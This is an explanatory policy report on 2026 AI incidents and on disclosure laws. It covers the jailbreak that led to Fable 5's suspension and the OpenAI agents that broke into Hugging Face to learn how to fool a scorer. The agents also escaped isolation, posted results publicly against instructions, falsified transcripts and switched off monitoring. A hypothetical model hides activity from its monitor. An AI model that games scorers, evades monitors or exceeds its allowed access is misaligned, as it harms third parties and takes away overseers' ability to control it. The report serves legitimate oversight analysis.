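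### Why Fable 5 went offline

The government intervened three days after Fable 5 became available. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of its safeguards, and their report had reached officials. Once jailbroken, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The Commerce Department issued the order under its powers over exports, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it decided that it could comply only by suspending the models for everyone.

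The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it also restricted internal deployment. That effect was accidental, since the company's American staff could have kept using the models without breaking the order.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic made the order public the same day and said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

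Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government early access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links these commitments to the Commerce Department's decision to drop the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers got Fable 5 back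 the next day.

Every government body that Anthropic mentions in its account of this work belongs to the executive branch. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that the United States has no set process for approving such models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

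### Whether Anthropic handled it well

Anthropic's supporters can point out that it described a dangerous model in detail while keeping it away from people who might misuse it. The security reason for restricting access was sound, and outside tests supported it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Project Glasswing was "really necessary", because he expected that within about six months freely downloadable models would match the leading ones at finding flaws. By June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. The company also published embarrassing incidents that it could have kept quiet. Other developers will now find it hard to argue that describing an internal model would endanger the public.

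Critics say a private company was handing out a strategically important capability as it liked. The journalist Kelsey Piper observed on the day of the launch that Anthropic now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project. No outside body reviewed its list of partners, and a hospital network that was not on the list had nobody else to turn to. Anthropic seemed to recognise the problem, since it suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work.

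I think Anthropic's supporters are largely right about disclosure from 7 April onwards, and its critics are largely right about who controlled access. Outsiders could learn from the long system card what the model could do, but they could not use it to challenge the choice of partners. Publishing the card also does not excuse the six weeks before the announcement, when Anthropic relied on a one-day internal review and dealt with dozens of incidents privately. The company could have told regulators about the model in February without telling attackers anything. It may have done so, but it has not said when it first briefed them.

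In April, though, there was no obvious public body to take over the choice of partners. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court, and when officials intervened in June, they explained very little and then negotiated privately with the company. Their intervention was a form of outside oversight, but it didn't give the public a better view of how the company or the officials were making decisions.

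Anthropic could have taken more modest steps, such as publishing its selection criteria in full, disclosing the dates of its briefings to governments, and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. It might have had good reason to keep some partners' names secret, because thieves could target those partners to get access to the model. By October security professionals could apply for any of three tiers of access, including some with fewer blocks on advanced cyber work, but their applications still went to Anthropic.

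## How long outsiders waited to learn of AI agent incidents in 2026

In the six weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic dealt with dozens of incidents privately. Later in 2026, several developers admitted that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) had entered other organisations' computer systems. Most of these agents were in training or testing, so customers could not have noticed anything wrong. The owners of the systems had an interest in knowing, but at least one waited nearly three months to find out.

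### When each incident happened and who heard about it

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party or authorities heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter real organisations' systems during tests | From April | Late July | Not established | 30 July for three cases, September for a fourth |
| Google's Gemini incident | May | Not established | Not established | September |
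| OpenAI's long-horizon model posts work on a public site against instructions | Probably by June | Soon afterwards | The post was visible at once | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents obtain unpublished Australian Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face caught the attack itself; OpenAI admitted its role on 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role |
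| An OpenAI model enters a real website during a test by the security firm Irregular | Not established | 29 July, from Irregular | Not established | 4 August |
| Models from OpenAI and another developer exceed the limits of a British government test | From 25 July | 3 August for OpenAI, from the testers | Testers noticed on 28 July | By 4 August |
| OpenAI's agents breach a New South Wales government system | About the end of September | Within two days | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

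Google confirmed the Gemini incident at least three months after it happened, but the reason for the delay is unclear without the dates of the events in between. The other delays had three causes: the company did not know what its agents had done, its staff saw the signs but misjudged their importance, or the company knew and did not tell outsiders. Better monitoring would help companies learn what their agents have done, and a duty to report would help when they know but stay silent. Misjudgement is harder to fix because the people who would have to raise the alarm do not think there is anything to report.

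### Incidents the companies had not noticed

Anthropic's records contained evidence of its models' intrusions for months before anyone looked for it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of past tests after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had left an outside tester's environment and gained access to the working systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic published the first three cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so it does not seem to have withheld them for long. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have barely shortened this wait.

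OpenAI was also slow to discover the attack on Hugging Face, which noticed it first. Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarises the company's report. Three days later, it announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible.

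OpenAI did not yet know of its own link to the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains how it found out. On 19 July a security alert led staff to agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident one day later, on 21 July.

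OpenAI had tools that might have caught the agents earlier. It was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its staff's coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat too favorable, since the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

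When outside testers run an evaluation, the developer may depend on them to learn of incidents. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases in a post of 4 August. Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after its test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. On 3 August it told OpenAI that it had identified 19 unsanctioned events, two of them involving an OpenAI model. So a government body was also slow to share information, taking six days from noticing the transfers to tell OpenAI, though it had already stopped the tests.

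### The warnings OpenAI misjudged

In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had several chances to see what was coming. The company had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and, in many of the tests, from the internet. Its own reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | Days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems |
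|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission | About 46 |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out an internal service | 6 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service | 4 |
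| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet; nobody at OpenAI notices | 3 |

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit. This seems fair for May, because a single agent that slips past a network restriction could look like a minor bug, and cheating on tests is a familiar problem in AI training.

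By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They knew that the isolation had failed, though not that an attack on another company would follow, and the test continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

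OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered, although a team had seen some in May and responders had seen more in June. The on-call staff dismissed the warning, and the leaders restarted the tests without having understood it. This differs from the case Kokotajlo worries about, in which a few leaders hear a warning and dismiss it. Executives still bear some responsibility, however, if it is true that two employees had told them months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly.

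On 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated training run used other people's credentials to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI's technical report described this activity on 26 August, three months later. OpenAI has no evidence that it contributed to the July attack, and it is unclear whether any employee knew of it at the time. An outsider might have taken it more seriously. Hugging Face, in particular, would have had good reason to ask what OpenAI's agents were doing on its platform.

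### Why Australia heard so late

OpenAI's agents obtained unpublished statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company learned of this in August, while reviewing old training incidents, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out.

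OpenAI eventually made contact through a publicly listed email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly revealed the breach about two weeks later. OpenAI says the agents did not reach personal health records.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had chosen whom to contact because they saw a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

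Both explanations are believable. Companies often investigate before they notify, because an early report may be wrong and cause needless alarm. But an email saying that the facts were incomplete would have let the agency begin its own investigation while OpenAI finished. Kwon conceded to the committee that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. The information gap was wider here than in the Hugging Face case, where Hugging Face caught the intruder itself. A national government with its own cybersecurity staff could learn about this breach only from the company that had caused it. The committee also had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it knew of no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, which covered at least five federal and state sites.

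Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic too was reporting on itself.

OpenAI also knew of an incident and did not disclose it when it paused its long-horizon model, an internal system that can work unsupervised for long periods. During a test, staff told the model to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it also posted them on a public code-sharing site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other developers had already seen the technique and were building on it without knowing that a model had escaped its restrictions to publish it.

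OpenAI described the pause only after restoring access, so nobody outside the company could comment beforehand on whether its new safeguards justified turning the model back on. In its 20 July post, the company said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards by this model since then. That same day, its security staff were linking other agent activity to the attack on Hugging Face. There is a reasonable case for repairing a fault before describing it publicly, but it does not apply to telling a regulator or an outside evaluator in confidence.

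### What independent investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. When they complained of gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more material.

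OpenAI limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also did not ask them to assess how it had investigated the attack or what it planned to change. The dates above depend partly on OpenAI's accounts of what engineers saw in May and why on-call staff let the June test continue, which METR had no mandate to check. METR also did not see the company's technical report before publication.

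OpenAI also had the right to remove anything from the investigators' report that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

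METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that some of its judgement calls in editing were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though METR says those agents are often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated.

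METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the answers to their test, which many people had assumed they were trying to steal. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that were communicating with one another. OpenAI's own post also discusses the scorer, but gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online.

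Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, readers cannot judge how far the company's wording encouraged the behaviour.

METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for independence while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to control what they publish and to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's broader proposal that companies log all such incidents and have independent researchers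 investigate the most serious, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### California's allegations

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading people about how safely it develops models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

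California says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents during testing more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. The figure does not show how many outside organisations were affected. Information Age's report on the Sydney hearing says OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, but these can't be matched one to one with the incidents, because one incident can involve several organisations and some may have involved none.

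*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) reports that outside researchers had independently found fewer incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. The complaint says nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

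OpenAI points to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new safeguards, and says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. It also objects that the suit singles it out. This objection has some force, because Anthropic's incidents had also gone unnoticed for months, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safety.

The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the state may count violations differently. A court order, and the documents the company might have to hand over, would matter far more.

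The most striking number in Bonta's lawsuit came from OpenAI, so other companies may conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents or look less hard for them. Companies that fear a similar lawsuit have a reason not to look, unless the law also punishes them for failing to do so.

### What changed after the disclosures

Once OpenAI understood what had happened at Hugging Face, it acted quickly. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, and two days later it stopped training and using the model at the centre of the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. OpenAI restarted that run two days later, according to its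 update on preparations for Astra.

The company also now requires automated monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where its stronger models use tools. Severe alerts page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the mistake of 27 June, when on-call staff received an alert but let the test continue.

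OpenAI might have made many of these changes even if it had told no one, since its own systems had been under attack. Disclosure had more effect on what others looked for, and Anthropic searched its old transcripts because OpenAI had gone public. OpenAI's wider review, which uncovered the Medicare access, goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost that Information Age puts at more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI's agents had left records, but until July nobody had thought it worth paying for a search on this scale.

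Outside pressure also grew. Australia set up a task force and is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI says it would support. American state attorneys general demanded more transparency, and federal inquiries followed. Even officials demanding answers could misunderstand basic facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model behind the attack, but the company had kept it in-house. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators partly as a response to political pressure.

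Kwon told the Australian committee that the new monitoring had let OpenAI warn New South Wales within 48 hours of a later breach, compared with 84 days for Medicare. The monitoring did not prevent that breach, however. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also describes OpenAI's own report, in early October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If agents do this during an intrusion, OpenAI may again not know that it has anything to disclose.

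## Laws that reach AI systems used only inside a company

AI companies disclosed much of what outsiders learned in 2026 about AI agents in training and testing, and they chose when to disclose it. California already had a law that covers models used only in-house. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules probably cover some of these models too. The differences are easiest to see by following one imaginary model through all three.

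Suppose a large AI company has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. In January 2027 it finishes training a model named Larch, which no customer will ever use. Staff in all three offices start using Larch on 1 February to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. In mid-March they let it launch training runs. On 12 April engineers discover that it has been hiding some of its activity from a monitor. They fix the problem and keep using Larch until 31 May, when the successor replaces it.

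If the company reports to both states at the end of each calendar quarter, they and the public would receive the following:

| Date | At the company | California receives | New York receives | The public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2027 | Training | Nothing directly | A disclosure statement about the company | The company's general safety framework, and its name on New York's list |
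| 1 February | Staff start using Larch | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new |
| Mid-March | Larch starts launching training runs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 31 March | Use continues | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | The same | Nothing new |
| 12 April | Engineers find the hidden activity | A report by 27 April, if the event meets the legal definition | A report by 15 April, on the same condition | Nothing new |
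| 31 May | Staff stop using Larch | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 30 June | Staff are using the successor | Second summary | Second summary | Nothing new |
| From January 2028 | | | | Anonymous, combined information about reported incidents |

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies before anyone uses Larch, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that will take more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must report on internal use.

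The company must publish a framework on its website that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover security for unreleased weights, the role of outside assessors, and internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must follow its framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But because the framework sets out general procedures, a reader might learn how the company would assess a model like Larch without learning that Larch exists.

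SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new model, including summaries of their risk assessments, but only when they deploy it. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, and giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. So the company never has to publish a report on Larch. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners. Whether it owed a public report in the weeks before it announced the model would depend on whether those partners' main purpose was to evaluate it.

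California's regulators would learn about Larch mainly from confidential summaries. Every three months, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The first would arrive 58 days after staff started using Larch, and the second a month after they stopped. The company may instead set another "reasonable schedule", a term the statute doesn't define, by telling the office in writing. If it reported only in January and July, staff could start and stop using Larch between two reports.

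The law doesn't define what belongs in a summary either. Its text doesn't require the company to name Larch, give its test scores or explain who is using it. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports and certain employee reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries. A California legislator would therefore have no clear right to see the summary that covers Larch.

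### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, after agreeing on changes to it with the legislature. She complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, which brought the law closer to California's. Descriptions of the December version are now out of date.

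The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines frontier developer, deployment and catastrophic risk as California does. The frameworks the two states require are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats them as fully so. But New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Neither state requires a public report on Larch.

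New York requires the company to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. The statement lists the company's main owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models. The office publishes the names of companies that have filed. It can charge $1,000 for each day without a valid statement, so using Larch for 120 days without one could cost $120,000, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs.

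The requirement for quarterly summaries is also slightly stronger than California's. A company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, so it can't decide by itself to report twice a year. The office may send the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The summaries are meant to be confidential, but the clause that exempts them from freedom-of-information requests refers to the wrong section of the Act, which could cause a dispute.

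The office can also adopt rules that add reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It might be able to ask for an inventory of internal models, or for notice when staff start using a new one, without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

The RAISE Act has a geographical limit that SB 53 lacks. It covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The company might therefore try to avoid the law by keeping Larch away from its New York staff. It is unclear whether the model would be "operating" in New York if those staff used it on servers in another state.

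### Whether European law applies

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Suppose Larch's developer has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how signatories will meet those duties.

Kwon and Casper think the Act probably reaches a model like Larch. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which can include supplying the system for its "own use", as in the Dublin office. It exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, and systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt either exemption would cover a system already doing operational work to speed up a commercial product.

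The Act has different rules for models and systems. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, but Larch never goes on sale. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the Act. Under this recital, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Larch has access to code, tools and computing clusters, so it is probably part of such a system.

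But Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The company would say this describes Larch. The European Commission could reply that Larch produced training data for a model the company is about to sell. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries of the Act are untested.

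The answer matters because the Code requires two very different documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes in general terms how the company manages risk. The Model Report gives detailed test results and, as Charnock and colleagues note, describes how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A Model Report on Larch would give the EU's AI Office much more information than either American state would get.

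For internal systems, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the framework, because the Code ties the Model Report to placing a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, since if internal use counts as placing Larch on the market, the Model Report should be due as well. The AI Office can request further documents, but it would first have to suspect there was something to ask about.

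### Reporting that the model hid its activity

Both American states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". This usually means that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. None of that has happened with Larch. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

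The company would decide whether Larch's hidden activity met this standard. If engineers put it down to a software fault, or thought that it had not materially raised the risk, they would not have to report it. If they did have to report it, these deadlines would apply:

| Law | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
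| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | The same 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Up to 15 days | As little as 2 days, depending on severity |

New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished, because the reporting period can begin before the company reaches a conclusion. The EU Code's reporting duty covers a model's whole life, including before release, but it applies to a different category of events, "serious incidents", which includes serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure.

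These deadlines would probably not have helped Australia much when OpenAI took 84 days to report its agents' access to Medicare statistics. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the report would have gone to California, and neither state's law requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered.

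The public would learn little from a report about Larch. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due a year later. An incident in April 2027 could appear in both states' 2028 reports, but readers could not tell which company or model it involved. The reports need not cover the quarterly summaries.

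### Misuse by the company's own leaders

Suppose that in April the chief executive tells Larch to search staff messages for critics and plan how to sideline two directors. The company would not have to mention this in its quarterly summaries, because it falls far below both states' threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. To meet the definition, the model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

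An executive who directs Larch closely is providing human oversight. Even a large cyberattack might fall outside the definition if a person supervised each step, though other laws would forbid it. SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but the threat to the directors would not count as one. The laws deal mainly with weapons and loss of control. They hardly address the danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, in which the model does what a few people want.

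Neither state's definition includes risks from lawful federal government activity. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If an agency took over much of Larch's work and the contract forbade the company to tell anyone, Larch could argue that it no longer had to send California a summary covering that work. The amended RAISE Act has no such clause, but a federal law could still override it. State law therefore offers less protection in the situation Kokotajlo worries about, where company leaders and the White House agree to keep a system secret.

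### What the laws leave to the company

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: they often leave unclear which internal uses they cover, they assess a system at fixed points in time, and they leave regulators unable to check what the company tells them.

The scope is unclear partly because neither state defines "extensively". Both require a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. The company could give Larch to 50 researchers in February, call that a pilot and postpone the review until March. Kwon and Casper treat this as a serious loophole, though the wording of the statutes makes it somewhat narrower. The quarterly summaries cover any assessment of internal use, extensive or not, and the incident deadlines don't depend on how extensively a model is used.

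They suggest that the law could instead depend on what the system does, such as whether it performs important work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. Larch would qualify under this test on its first day. But regulators would still have to trust the company's description of the system. The law could also limit how much computing power a company may use to run a model before meeting its duties. That would be easier to check, but it might miss a dangerous model that staff used sparingly.

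A fixed assessment goes out of date because the company keeps changing Larch. Suppose the company makes the model 2% more useful for AI research each week. No single change looks important, but after 17 weeks Larch is about 40% more useful, since $1.02^{17} \approx 1.40$. Larch also gained the power to launch training runs in mid-March. The summary on 31 March might mention that, or it might rely on an assessment from January.

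Both states also require a framework to explain when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper see this as a supplement to the quarterly reports, but one weakened by letting the company set the test. It doesn't help at all with Larch, because the disclosures are the public reports due on deployment. The EU Code is better here because it tells companies to update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gains access to new tools. But the company judges whether a change is material, and the rule helps only if Larch has a Model Report to update.

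Kwon and Casper call the third gap information asymmetry. California's emergency office gets a summary without the tests behind it, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to inspect the company or question its engineers. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law dropped that requirement. A company must still explain in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but SB 53 doesn't require it to let one examine Larch.

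The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further in some ways. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a system without complying applies only once the system leaves the company's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the rules with an internal system for years without anyone outside noticing.

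A company that misleads the states takes some legal risk. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this seems to include statements in a confidential summary. Only each state's attorney general can sue for penalties. In California, a court can impose at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York allows $3 million for repeat violations. If Larch gives the company a few months' lead over its competitors, penalties of this size are unlikely to worry its leaders much.

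Kwon and Casper mention stronger options, including penalties that rise with a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing products until the company shows that its internal use complies. The ban would probably be the most effective because it would threaten the company's income, but it would still depend on someone discovering the violation.

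Little official evidence so far shows how the laws work in practice. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but California's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so it may not settle what SB 53 requires for internal use.

### What Charnock and colleagues would add

The states require a summary but specify almost nothing about its contents. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions, under four headings, for companies to answer about their internal models. The table below also separates questions mainly about the model itself from those whose answers would show something about how management has chosen to use it.

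| Heading | What mainly describes the model | What shows a choice by management |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Its relation to released models; its scores on tests of AI research; how far it surpasses public models in important areas | The share of the company's internal AI computing that goes to internal models |
| Usage | None | The tasks staff give it; how long it works without human steering; how much of its training code human experts review, and how |
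| Safety mitigations | Its scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor it | The safeguards in place; how hard staff have tried to defeat them |
| Governance | None | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; the behaviour staff watch for and how they plan to respond; how often the company reviews its practices; who has access |

"Training code" here means changes to the systems that produce the company's leading models, whether or not an AI wrote them.

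The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. Starting to use Larch would presumably count as such a change, as would letting it launch training runs. Regulators would then hear about the model at the beginning of February instead of the end of March. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular standalone report to a section in a system card. A model like Larch never gets a system card, so a section in one would not cover it.

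They also pick four questions that they think offer large benefits with only small drawbacks. The questions are how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, which worrying behaviour the company monitors for and how it would respond, and what share of the changes to its training systems human experts review.

The answers would have made the summary on 31 March much more useful. California's office could have seen that Larch was well ahead of any public model and that staff were reviewing, say, only a tenth of the changes to the training code. It might then have asked the company why.

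### Trade secrets, racing and burden

Charnock and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets through public summaries, short delays and confidential reports. The company might tell the public only that it uses internal models for coding and data generation, and briefly delay disclosing how Larch relates to its commercial models.

Delaying publication protects the company, but it leaves the public less able to act on the information. If the company published its February report in May, Larch would be in use for only a few more weeks. Outsiders could criticise the decision to deploy it but would have little time to change it. Delay therefore suits technical details better than it suits the fact that a powerful new model is in use.

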